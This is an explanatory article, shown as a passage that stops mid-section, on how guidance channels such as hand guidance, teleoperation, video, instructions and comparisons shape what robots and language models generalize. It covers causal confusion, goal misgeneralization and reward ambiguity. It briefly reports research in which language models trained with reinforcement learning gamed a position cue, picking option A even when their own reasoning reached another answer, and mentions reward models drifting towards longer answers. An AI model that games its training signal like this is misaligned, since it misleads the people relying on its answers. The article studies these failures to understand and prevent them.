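# How the channel of human guidance shapes what robots and language models learn to generalize

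## What a guidance channel is and how a learner can draw the wrong lesson

A guidance channel is a way for a person to convey what they want to a machine that learns. People can teach a robot by moving its arm by hand, controlling it from a distance, doing the task in front of a camera, describing the task in words, or saying which of two attempts was better. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from written examples and from people's judgements of their answers.

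The person has a goal in mind, the intention. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes (camera images, joint positions, the text so far) to what it does next. The intention can't be put into the policy directly, so training uses a record of what the person did, said or chose, and many policies usually fit that record equally well. Some of these policies rely on a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right behaviour in training but was not a reason for it. The practical question is whether the channel affects which policy training produces, and whether some channels make particular mistakes more likely.

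### Clearing a table in five ways

Take a household robot that has to clear the table after dinner. Plates go to the sink, and wine glasses need a gentle grip.

In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm through the task. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) explains that the arm is passive while the person moves it, so the recording contains positions but no motor commands. The robot has to replay the movement afterwards to recover the commands, and the replay also provides camera images without the teacher's hand in them. A person can also correct the robot by pushing its arm while it moves, for example away from the table's edge as it carries a plate. In that case, the recording captures a change to the robot's existing motion.

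In teleoperation, a person drives the robot through a device. With a virtual reality controller, the gripper follows the movement of the person's hand. With a spacemouse, which resembles a joystick, the person sets the gripper's direction and speed. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ranks recordings from the robot itself as the most directly usable data but also the most expensive, since every hour requires a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene.

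Video needs no robot. A camera records the person clearing the table by hand, which captures real physics, skilled fingers and ordinary kitchens. Because the video contains no robot actions, engineers have to reconstruct the motion of the hands and convert it for a machine with a different reach, fingers and appearance. This mismatch is called the embodiment gap.

An instruction such as "put the plates in the sink and leave the glasses" takes two seconds to say and picks out exactly the objects that matter. It doesn't specify how to grip the plates, so it works only if earlier training has connected words with movements.

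In a comparison, the robot makes two attempts and the person picks the better one, while in a rating the person scores a single attempt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that such judgements are much easier to give than demonstrations and do not require the person to be good at the task. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adds that a demonstrator has to imagine good behaviour out of a vast number of possibilities, while someone who compares attempts reacts to behaviour the robot has already produced. Only if the robot tries balancing a plate on a wine glass can a person who would never have thought of it reject it.

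### How training turns the record into behaviour

Behavioural cloning treats a demonstration as a list of pairs, each containing an observation and the action the teacher took. Training adjusts the policy until its actions match the teacher's as closely as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train programs to label photographs. Supervised fine-tuning does the same for a language model, with a prompt as the observation and an example answer as the action to reproduce.

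Many current robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a model of images and text. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) defines a VLA as taking a camera image, an instruction and optionally the state of the robot's body, and outputting a short sequence of actions. Training maximises the probability of the actions in expert demonstrations, so this too is imitation. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each demonstration typically pairs a whole sequence of images and actions with just one high-level instruction, an imbalance that can let the model learn visual shortcuts.

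Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour with a higher total. In chess the reward is easy to write down. For a well-cleared table it is not, and so engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and supply the number. Most of them use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, which Kaufmann and colleagues give as:

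P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two attempts, R is the total score the reward model assigns to an attempt, and P is the probability that the person prefers τ₁. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Some versions add a coefficient for how reliably the teacher picks the better option. An attempt's total is the sum of the scores for its individual steps, so training has to divide the credit for one choice among hundreds of steps. The choice doesn't show which step decided it.

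Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. People compare attempts, which for a language model are answers to a prompt. The comparisons are used to train the reward model, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well on it, often with further rounds on fresh attempts. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a reward model trained to predict comparisons can do so well and still guide the policy's training badly.

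### The brake light

Causal confusion is reliance on a spurious cue in place of the feature that caused the teacher's choice. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two policies learn to drive by behavioural cloning from the same recordings, one with the full view from the driver's seat and the other with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so a policy that sees it can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. This fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking and stays dark until someone brakes. The policy without the dashboard has to rely on the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

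The example is imaginary, but de Haan and colleagues then deliberately produced the effect in Atari video games by overlaying a symbol on the screen that showed the previous action. In Pong, the policy that received the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cited an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A policy with access to the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one without it. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had roughly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot.

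Low error on fresh demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a policy has learned the right cue, because the light accompanies braking in the new recordings too. Someone has to break the correlation, for instance by switching the light on artificially and asking the expert what to do.

Researchers now use the term for a family of failures, which Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. Their examples include a driving policy that learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that repeat their previous action. Each failure has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Guo and colleagues also cite work that disputes the causal diagnosis and attributes the failures to covariate shift, in which the policy's own small errors lead it into situations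 that the demonstrations never covered.

Guo and colleagues wanted a small network to learn corrections to a large robot model from a human operator who takes over when the robot errs. The network is trained to predict the operator's action minus the large model's action. If it also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly and is left to learn the operator's whole movement from scratch. They prove that learning the correction is then identical to learning the whole movement, whatever the training data, so more data does not eliminate the shortcut. They removed the input, and the resulting system raised a robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53% with two hours of human data.

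Other spurious cues come from the recording conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion happened more often in front of a particular background colour. The failures were traced to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, and rebalancing the data brought the success rate to 84%.

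### The coin

A learner can also remain skilled but pursue the wrong goal, unlike a confused driving policy, which drives badly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

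The agent still collected many coins because they often lay in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference, so the 59% success rate is hardly evidence that the agent even partly understood the goal.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. By their definition, a system's goal has misgeneralized if, in a new situation, the system can still do the intended task but its behaviour fits a different goal. This can happen even when all the feedback in training was correct. An agent that gets stuck when its camera image is turned upside down has failed, but its goal has not misgeneralized, because it no longer does anything coherent. "Goal" here describes behaviour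 and doesn't require the system to have a desire or inner representation.

Whether such behaviour counts as an error depends on what the teacher meant. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is correct if the designer wanted yellow things, but the designer could also have wanted lines, and the training was consistent with both goals.

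Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) applied the CoinRun design to language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate. When the answers were shuffled at test time, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models worked out the right number in their written reasoning but still picked A. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided this, so having the correct answer always at A does not by itself determine the outcome. In robotics, *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports VLAs that skilfully carry out a familiar task instead of the one requested.

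Reward models are open to the same confusion. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small simulated worlds to show it. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Good attempts end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model that learns from comparisons can learn to reward calm water. The agent can then earn its reward by stopping anywhere.

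### Where the channel comes in

A dashboard light or a badly placed coin could mislead a learner however it is taught. The channel matters because it can create or remove such coincidences in three ways.

A guidance channel can leave some goals indistinguishable. Suppose a person demonstrates clearing the table flawlessly a thousand times. The recordings contain no broken glass and no forgotten plate, so a learner can't tell from them which would be worse. One comparison between an attempt that breaks a glass and an attempt that forgets a plate would address the question directly. Comparisons also leave some differences undetectable, since adding ten points to both totals in the Bradley-Terry formula leaves every probability unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out this ambiguity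 mathematically for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons. Often several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Ten extra points for every attempt change no decision, but the size of the penalty for a broken glass matters as soon as the robot has to hurry.

A guidance channel can distort the teacher's choices. Li and colleagues represent this distortion with a modifier, φ, which turns what the person would do into what is recorded and differs from device to device. Joystick-style controllers, for example, make straight lines easy. A person who would naturally move a plate around a wine glass in an arc may steer it along two straight segments instead, and behavioural cloning then copies the corner along with the rest of the motion. Judgements get distorted too. Metz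 and colleagues mention that people tend to prefer longer or more expert-sounding answers from language models.

The channel also determines which situations are recorded. A remote operator has to work where the robot is, while someone with a camera can film in any kitchen. Small differences in coverage can have large effects. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When training episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, and the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training with 100-step episodes fixed this. But variety alone is not always enough. In the simple simulated worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*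 (2025), training on randomly varied environments still produced the wrong goal, and methods that searched for environments where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result were more robust.

Any of these effects can produce the same visible error. Suppose the trained robot always starts with the plates on the left. The demonstrations may be consistent with both a preference for that order and no preference at all. The joystick may have made the left side easier to reach. Or the dirty plates may have been on the left in every recording. Recording more tables with the same joystick is a sensible remedy in the last case, if the tables differ, but it may not help in the others.

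### Noise and bias

The benefit of more data also depends on the kind of error in it. Metz and colleagues distinguish the precision of feedback, meaning how little it varies when someone repeats it, from its freedom from systematic error, or bias. More data averages out random variation, or noise, but doesn't remove bias.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose a remote operator sets each cup down with a random scatter of 2 centimetres around the spot they were aiming for, and the controller also drags every placement 1 centimetre towards the robot. A policy that learns the average placement from n demonstrations has an expected squared error of

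bias² + scatter²/n = 1 + 4/n

in square centimetres. One demonstration gives 5, a hundred give 1.04 and ten thousand give 1.0004. The scatter has vanished, and the robot now puts the cup in the wrong place very consistently.

The same is true of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for occasional slips and even makes use of them, since a near-even split between two attempts indicates a small difference in quality. But if people regularly favour the longer of two answers, their agreement looks like a real difference in quality, and each further comparison strengthens the reward model's preference for length. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about robot data, where a larger dataset may help little if it is collected under systematically biased conditions.

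Bias is also harder to notice than noise. Asking the same question twice exposes noise because the answers disagree, whereas a biased teacher gives the same wrong answer both times. Metz and colleagues suggest checking feedback against a reference set with known correct values, where one exists, or combining sources of feedback so that one can correct for another's biases.

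## Working out what each channel leaves undetermined

Some gaps in a signal can be predicted before anyone collects data. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a way to calculate them that works for every guidance channel. They treat each signal as a choice from the options open to the person, which are called the choice set. A person who demonstrates one path has chosen it over all the others, and a person who presses the off switch has chosen to stop the robot rather than let it continue.

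People don't always pick the best option, so the choice is noisy. For a person with a given goal, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward that the goal assigns to the robot behaviour resulting from c, and the sum covers every option c′ in the choice set. The rationality coefficient, β, expresses how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

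The learner then works backwards with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have made the observed choice, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A choice that is equally probable under two goals can't separate them. The channels differ in their choice sets and in how an option translates into robot behaviour:

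| Channel | What the person chose from | Robot behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every path the robot could have taken | the demonstrated path |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Comparison | the two attempts on show | the preferred attempt |
| Words | every instruction the person could have given | any path that fits the instruction, all equally likely |

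Ratings also fit the scheme, as choices of a number on a scale. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats them this way in a simulation of six feedback types.

Only in a comparison can the learner observe the choice set, meaning the options the person chose from. For the other channels, engineers have to guess those options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. An unseen choice set is still useful because it can be very large. A demonstration, for example, counts as choosing the best of all possible paths, which are more than anyone could show a person.

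### Four paths across a room

Suppose a robot can cross a room by four paths: short on carpet, short on tile, long on carpet and long on tile. The teacher cares either only about shortness or only about carpet, and the learner initially considers these equally likely. A path's reward is 1 if it has the feature the teacher cares about and 0 otherwise. With β = 2, a path with reward 1 gets a weight of exp(2), about 7.4, and a path with reward 0 gets a weight of 1.

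The teacher demonstrates the short carpet path. If they care about shortness, the two short paths weigh 7.4 each and the two long ones 1 each, so the probability of this demonstration is 7.4/16.8, or 44%. If they care about carpet, the two carpet paths weigh 7.4 each instead, and the probability is still 44%. The odds between the two preferences therefore stay even, even if the teacher repeats the same demonstration a thousand times.

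Now the learner asks the teacher to compare short tile with long carpet, and the teacher picks short tile. A teacher who cares about shortness makes this choice with probability 7.4/8.4, or 88%, and one who cares about carpet makes it 12% of the time. The learner then assigns an 88% probability to the teacher caring about shortness, and a second such answer would raise it to 98%.

However, a badly chosen comparison is useless. Between short carpet and long tile, both kinds of teacher prefer short carpet 88% of the time, so the learner can't tell from the answer which kind of teacher it has. A demonstration can also be as good as the best comparison if the room offers different paths. If the short carpet path is removed, a teacher who cares about shortness demonstrates short tile with probability 7.4/9.4, and one who cares about carpet does so with probability 1/9.4. The ratio is 7.4 to 1,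 the same as for the informative comparison, so a learner who sees short tile demonstrated again assigns 88% probability to the teacher caring about shortness. Coverage therefore matters as well as format. Someone who suspects that demonstrations have failed to separate two goals can switch to comparisons or change the room so that the goals favor different paths.

If the teacher can say either "take a short path" or "take a carpet path" and says the first, the learner assigns only a 73% probability to the teacher caring about shortness. A human listener would be much surer, because they would hear the sentence as a statement of the goal. The scheme scores an instruction only by the average reward of the paths it leads to, which here are the two short paths, weighted equally. That average is 1 for someone who cares about shortness and 0.5 for someone who cares about carpet, since one of the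 two short paths is carpeted.

Verbal guidance also depends on the robot connecting words to the right things in the room. *Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game and found that language lost more of its effectiveness than demonstrations did when teacher and learner perceived their surroundings differently, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information.

The four paths also show how a wrong choice set can make a learner overconfident. Suppose the joystick can't manage the tight turns on either short path, so the teacher can only choose between the two long ones, and picks long carpet. A learner that assumes all four paths were available becomes 88% sure that the teacher wants carpet, because it mistakes the joystick's limitation for a preference. With the correct choice set, it would be 64% sure, since a teacher who cares only about shortness would pick carpet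 half the time.

### What unlimited feedback could settle

More feedback through a channel helps only if it can distinguish between the rewards that are still possible. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare channels by how much ambiguity each would leave after unlimited feedback. They describe every path by a list of features, such as its length or the time spent on carpet, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Each piece of feedback rules out the weights that contradict it. The researchers prove that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops.

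Comparisons can rank any two paths, including two poor attempts, or an attempt that began in the kitchen and another that began in the hall. A demonstration shows that the best path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point, but it doesn't rank the second-best path against the worst. A correction relates two paths that begin in the same place.

The proofs assume that the teacher never makes a mistake, which amounts to an infinite β. Under that assumption, a single mistake would permanently rule out the true weights. The proofs also assume that the teacher can judge every pair of possible paths, and a thousand paths form 499,500 pairs. The treatment of demonstrations works when the outcome of each action is certain. If chance plays a part, the best way of driving doesn't always produce the best path, because a careful driver may have bad luck while a reckless one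 gets home early.

Comparisons must also reveal some ordering that the other channel leaves open. When the other channel is corrections, this requires at least two starting points. When it is demonstrations, the four-path room fails the condition. A flawless teacher who cares only about shortness will sometimes demonstrate the short carpet path and sometimes the short tile path, so the learner can conclude that the teacher is exactly indifferent to carpet. The same teacher's strict preferences reveal only that short paths beat long ones, which is also true for someone who slightly likes or dislikes carpet. Comparisons would reveal as much as demonstrations here if the teacher could answer "no difference".

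The order changes when there is little feedback. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in a small simulated grid and measured how much of the space of weights remained consistent with them. Demonstrations left the least at every amount of feedback, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces onwards. A demonstration constrains the weights at every step by contrasting the best action with the alternatives, whereas a comparison adds a single constraint. Each counts as one piece of feedback, so the results don't reflect the extra work of demonstrating.

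The most important limit in practice applies to every channel. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback of all kinds in one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward, if another environment allows differences between paths that the first one doesn't. If every short path in a house is carpeted and every long one is tiled, no demonstration, push or comparison of real paths can show whether the teacher wants short paths or carpeted ones. The robot could then choose the wrong path in a house where the short paths are tiled and the long ones carpeted.

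They therefore wrote an algorithm that first picks environments whose differences complement each other and then picks feedback within them. In a test with 50 simple grid layouts, 10 of them held back, robots taught this way performed perfectly on the unseen layouts, while robots taught with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did considerably worse. The algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the exact reward and how every training layout works, so it is more useful for showing the value of good coverage than for teaching robots in a household.

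In a second set of layouts, which contained lava, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops, although comparisons rank higher in the unlimited-data proof. Two randomly chosen attempts rarely differed in whether the agent touched lava, whereas the stops clustered just before the agent touched it, where the most important part of the reward lay.

### Changes that the data cannot detect

In their analysis of ambiguity, Skalse and colleagues allowed any reward function, not only weighted sums. One change to the reward that can escape detection is to pay the robot for progress. Give it a bonus for every step towards the sink and charge it the same amount for every step away. On any complete route to the sink from a given starting point, the payments add up to the same total, so no choice between routes changes. The general form is

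R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ scores each situation (here, by how close it is to the sink) and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Demonstrations can't reveal whether the teacher values progress or only arrival. Comparisons of whole attempts from the same starting point can't either. Comparisons of short clips can, because a clip may end before the payments have cancelled out.

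Demonstrations, unlike comparisons, also can't show how a teacher values each possible outcome of an action, because they depend only on the action's average value. Suppose a robot can carry a glass across a wet floor, where one crossing in ten breaks the glass, or take a detour that has a value of −1. One teacher gives a safe crossing +1 and a breakage −10, while another gives them 0 and −1. Crossing averages −0.1 for both teachers, so both prefer it to the detour and their demonstrations look the same. In a house with a more slippery floor, where half the crossings break the glass, the averages are −4.5 and −0.5, and only the first teacher would want the detour. Asking each teacher to compare a safe crossing with a breakage would have revealed the difference in the original house, if the comparison were repeated enough times to show how strongly each preferred the safe crossing.

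Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, rewards that fit the old demonstrations perfectly can assign almost any value to that action. Even a small mismatch between a simulator and a real kitchen could cause this. The result holds only when the reward depends on the action's outcome, as in the glass example.

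Repeating the comparisons reveals how far apart the outcomes are in value only because the teacher sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them more often when the values are close. Three outcomes might be worth 1, 2 and 2.5 to one person and 1, 2 and 10 to another. If neither person ever makes a mistake, they answer every comparison identically, because they rank the outcomes the same way. But a robot that has to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and best should choose the middle outcome for the first person (the toss averages 1.75) and the toss for the second (it averages 5.5). If both people instead make mistakes as the choice formula describes, with β = 1, the first picks 2.5 over 2 in 62% of comparisons, while the second picks 10 over 2 almost every time.

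This benefit depends on the exact form of the errors, and it requires the teacher to judge the same pair repeatedly. Still, it complicates the idea that a channel becomes more informative as its users become more accurate.

Most of these ambiguities are harmless for a robot that only has to behave as well as possible in the environment where it was taught. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they don't show how much better one outcome is than another, which the robot needs to know when outcomes are uncertain. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data that leave different things undetermined reduces the ambiguity more than using either alone. But within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar things undetermined, so they suggest collecting data from several environments, as Larian and colleagues do.

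### Misjudging how reliable the teacher is

All of these calculations need a value for β, and engineers have often left it at 1 or used one fixed number for every channel. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this harms reward learning.

Overestimating the teacher's reliability is the more dangerous mistake. In the earlier comparisons between short tile and long carpet, a teacher whose true β is 0.5 would pick the path they prefer only 62% of the time. If they gave five answers, there would be a 28% chance that most were wrong. When the answers split three to two, a learner that uses the correct β assigns a probability of 62% to the majority view. A learner that assumes β = 5 assigns it more than 99%, whether or not the majority is right.

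Underestimating β mostly makes the learner slower to commit to a reward. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if the teacher is perfect, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the data whatever β the learner assumes. But when the teacher makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring on the low side when choosing β.

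When a learner combines several channels, using the same β for all of them can reverse its conclusion. Suppose the teacher gives two demonstrations in the room without a short carpet path and takes the long carpet path both times, using a joystick so awkward that β is 0.5. The teacher also chooses short tile over long carpet in one comparison, where β is 2. A learner that uses β = 2 throughout gives all three choices equal weight and becomes 88% sure that the teacher wants carpet. With the correct values, the two demonstrations together carry half the weight of the comparison, and the learner is 73% sure that the teacher wants a short path.

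Ghosal and colleagues estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They gave simulated teachers a known reward, collected feedback on it, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. With four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each, the learner did about as well as one given the true β. When the teachers were very unreliable, it did clearly better than a learner with β left at 1.

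They then tested it with seven people, who gave demonstrations by steering a marker across a grid of coloured tiles and also compared finished routes. The researchers deliberately made steering hard: the grid advanced six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the system could also choose which kind of feedback to request. It made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study confirms that β can differ between channels for the same person and task, but it can't show which channel is generally more reliable, because the researchers built the difference into the interface.

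The teacher's reliability also affects which channel is more informative. In the simulations, when teachers were equally reliable in both channels, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons only if the teacher was reliable. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so it can reveal a lot, but an unreliable teacher will often choose a path that reveals little. A well-chosen comparison offers only two options, and either choice is informative. This counts against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

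β is designed to describe noise, but people also have systematic biases. In one simulation, the teacher was short-sighted and also gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an attempt. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 when the robot does as well as it would with the true reward and 1 when it does no better than chance. It was 0.37 with β left at 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. For teachers who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, fitting β didn't help. A low β tells the learner to trust the teacher less, but it doesn't reveal the direction in which the teacher is wrong.

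A person's bias can distort the guidance they give through one channel but not another. Someone with a mistaken idea of how the robot moves will plan poor demonstrations but can still judge two completed attempts. Engineers who know about such a bias can switch channels instead of modeling it.

Measuring β with real people is still awkward. The method requires them to pursue an assigned reward as if it were their own, and to be just as reliable when expressing their real wishes. A single value of β per channel also leaves out changes in the person during a session, which is why Metz and colleagues include the teacher's knowledge and exhaustion in their formal description of feedback.

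### Showing and doing

In the four-path room, a person who cares only about taking a short path has no reason to prefer tile to carpet. If they know a robot is watching, they have a reason to take the short tile path, because only that path would make their goal clear. The choice formula describes someone doing the task, and someone teaching it may behave differently.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who chooses each path according to what an observer would conclude from it:

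P(path | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | path)^α

The higher α is, the more strongly the teacher favours revealing paths. An experiment tested this idea with 59 people, who moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were told to reach a goal, and others to show a partner where it was. Certain goals could be reached by two equally long routes, one of which looked for several steps as if it could also lead to a different goal. People showing a partner the goal took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those told only to reach it, even though arriving at the goal would have identified it anyway.

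In a second experiment, some tile colours were safe and stepping on others lost points. People doing the task walked efficiently to the end, while people demonstrating it made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards from demonstrations learned more accurately from the demonstrators' paths than from the efficient ones, although it did not model teaching.

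Behavioural cloning would learn badly from the same recordings, because it would copy the detours and loops as part of the task. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes how a parent showing a child how to tie shoes slows down, exaggerates, pauses and repeats the important steps. The child understands that these extras are for their benefit, but a policy cloned from the demonstration would copy the slowness and pauses too. Advice to "demonstrate clearly" may therefore help some training methods but harm behavioural cloning.

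A robot could be improved by having it expect people to teach and interpret their behaviour accordingly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if that expectation is wrong. In the paper's example, a robot knows that pavement is allowed and has to work out whether grass is too. If both are allowed, a person who is just walking picks each half the time, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

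Now the robot sees someone take the pavement. With even prior odds, a robot that reads people literally assigns a 67% probability to grass being forbidden. A robot that expects teaching is certain of it, since a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was only walking, this certainty may be unfounded. The opposite mistake, reading a teacher literally, is milder because the robot still reaches the right conclusion, but with too little confidence.

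Milli and Dragan prove that the asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Suppose the person is teaching and the robot interprets their actions literally. If the person switches to just doing the task, the payoff can't rise, because by assumption teaching works at least as well with a literal robot. If the robot then switches to interpreting the actions as teaching, the payoff still can't rise, because a literal interpretation is the best response to someone who is just doing the task. So a robot that interprets actions as teaching, paired with a person who isn't teaching, never does better than the original pair.

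They checked this against the paths that people had taken in the coloured-tile experiment. The robot that expected teaching did much worse than the literal robot with people who were only doing the task. Even with people who had been asked to teach, it did no better than the literal robot, and slightly worse on average. One reason was that people varied. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who had been asked to teach, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who had not. In simulations with that mixture of teachers, the robot that expected teaching lost about ten percentage points of accuracy, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

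A more accurate model of human behaviour did not help the robot. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how this can happen. They compare two models of the same nine observations. One makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as the other does, but gives a lower probability to the goals that actually produced it. Inferring a goal depends on how much more likely the behaviour is under one goal than under another, and a model can predict behaviour well overall while getting that ratio wrong. Milli and Dragan suggest working instead on robots that are simple enough for people to teach well.

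## Choosing between guiding a robot by hand and driving it remotely

Under the choice model from the previous section, the learner draws the same conclusion about what a person wants whether they pull the robot's arm along a path or steer it along the same path with a joystick. In practice, the two methods rarely produce the same recording, because the method affects which paths people produce, which sensor readings accompany them, and what people can see and feel while they work.

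### How each recording is made

During hand guidance, the motors support the arm's weight, which is called gravity compensation, so a person can move it with little effort. A computer stores the gripper's position and angle many times a second. Someone then puts the objects back where they started, and the robot replays the motion by steering towards each stored position in turn. Each action in the training data is the difference between the stored position and the robot's actual position.

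Replaying a hand-guided motion works while the gripper moves freely, but it can fail when the task requires force. When a person guides the gripper to press the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer, the recording contains the gripper's path to the bottom of the stroke, but not how hard the person pushed. In the replay, the robot pushes in proportion to the gap between its target and its actual position, so if the gap is small, it may not push hard enough to overcome the pump's spring. Li and colleagues ran into this problem and had no force sensor. When a first replay failed, they ran a second one that corrected for the first one's errors. The second replay pressed the pump, but the correction made the recorded commands jerky.

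Demonstrations given with a virtual reality controller don't need to be replayed, because the recording contains the commands that moved the robot. The gripper follows the person's hand only while they hold down a button. When they run out of room or can't turn their wrist any further, they release the button, move their hand back and press again. Engineers call this clutching, and the robot's arm stays still while it happens. A spacemouse avoids clutching, since the gripper keeps moving as long as the person pushes the knob. A gamepad has separate controls for moving the gripper and turning it, so people tend to do one after the other.

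In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had operators control the robot with hand gestures, using a sensor that tracks the bare hand. The robot follows the operator's hand while the hand is closed and stops when it opens, so this method involves clutching too. The operator rolls the gripper by drawing a circle with a finger.

Some laboratories use leader arms, copies of the robot's arms that the operator moves and the robot mirrors. *ModPack* (Citron, Zbizika and colleagues, 2026) mounts a pair on a backpack, with motors that resist the operator when the robot presses against something. This restores some of the feel of hand guidance without the replay.

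A hand-held gripper lets a person record demonstrations without a robot. The person carries a gripper like the robot's, fitted with cameras, and software later reconstructs the gripper's path.

### Consistent actions and varied states

Li and colleagues write the distortion that a device introduces, φ, as

(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

where s is the recorded state, a is the recorded action, π_H is the person's own way of doing the task, x is the device and ρ is the physics of the scene. The physics belongs in the formula because a device can distort one task and leave another intact. Hand guidance captures the motion of reaching for a drawer well but loses the force needed to press a pump.

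Nobody can observe π_H directly, so φ describes the problem without measuring it. Li and colleagues therefore measured two properties of the resulting data, which they took from earlier work by Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh. Action consistency means that the recordings contain similar actions in similar situations. They calculated its opposite:

action variance = (1/N) Σ (a − ā)²

The sum covers all N recorded moments, and ā is the average action at the moments when the robot's body was in the most similar positions. For the main demonstrator's data, this average covers the 200 nearest moments.

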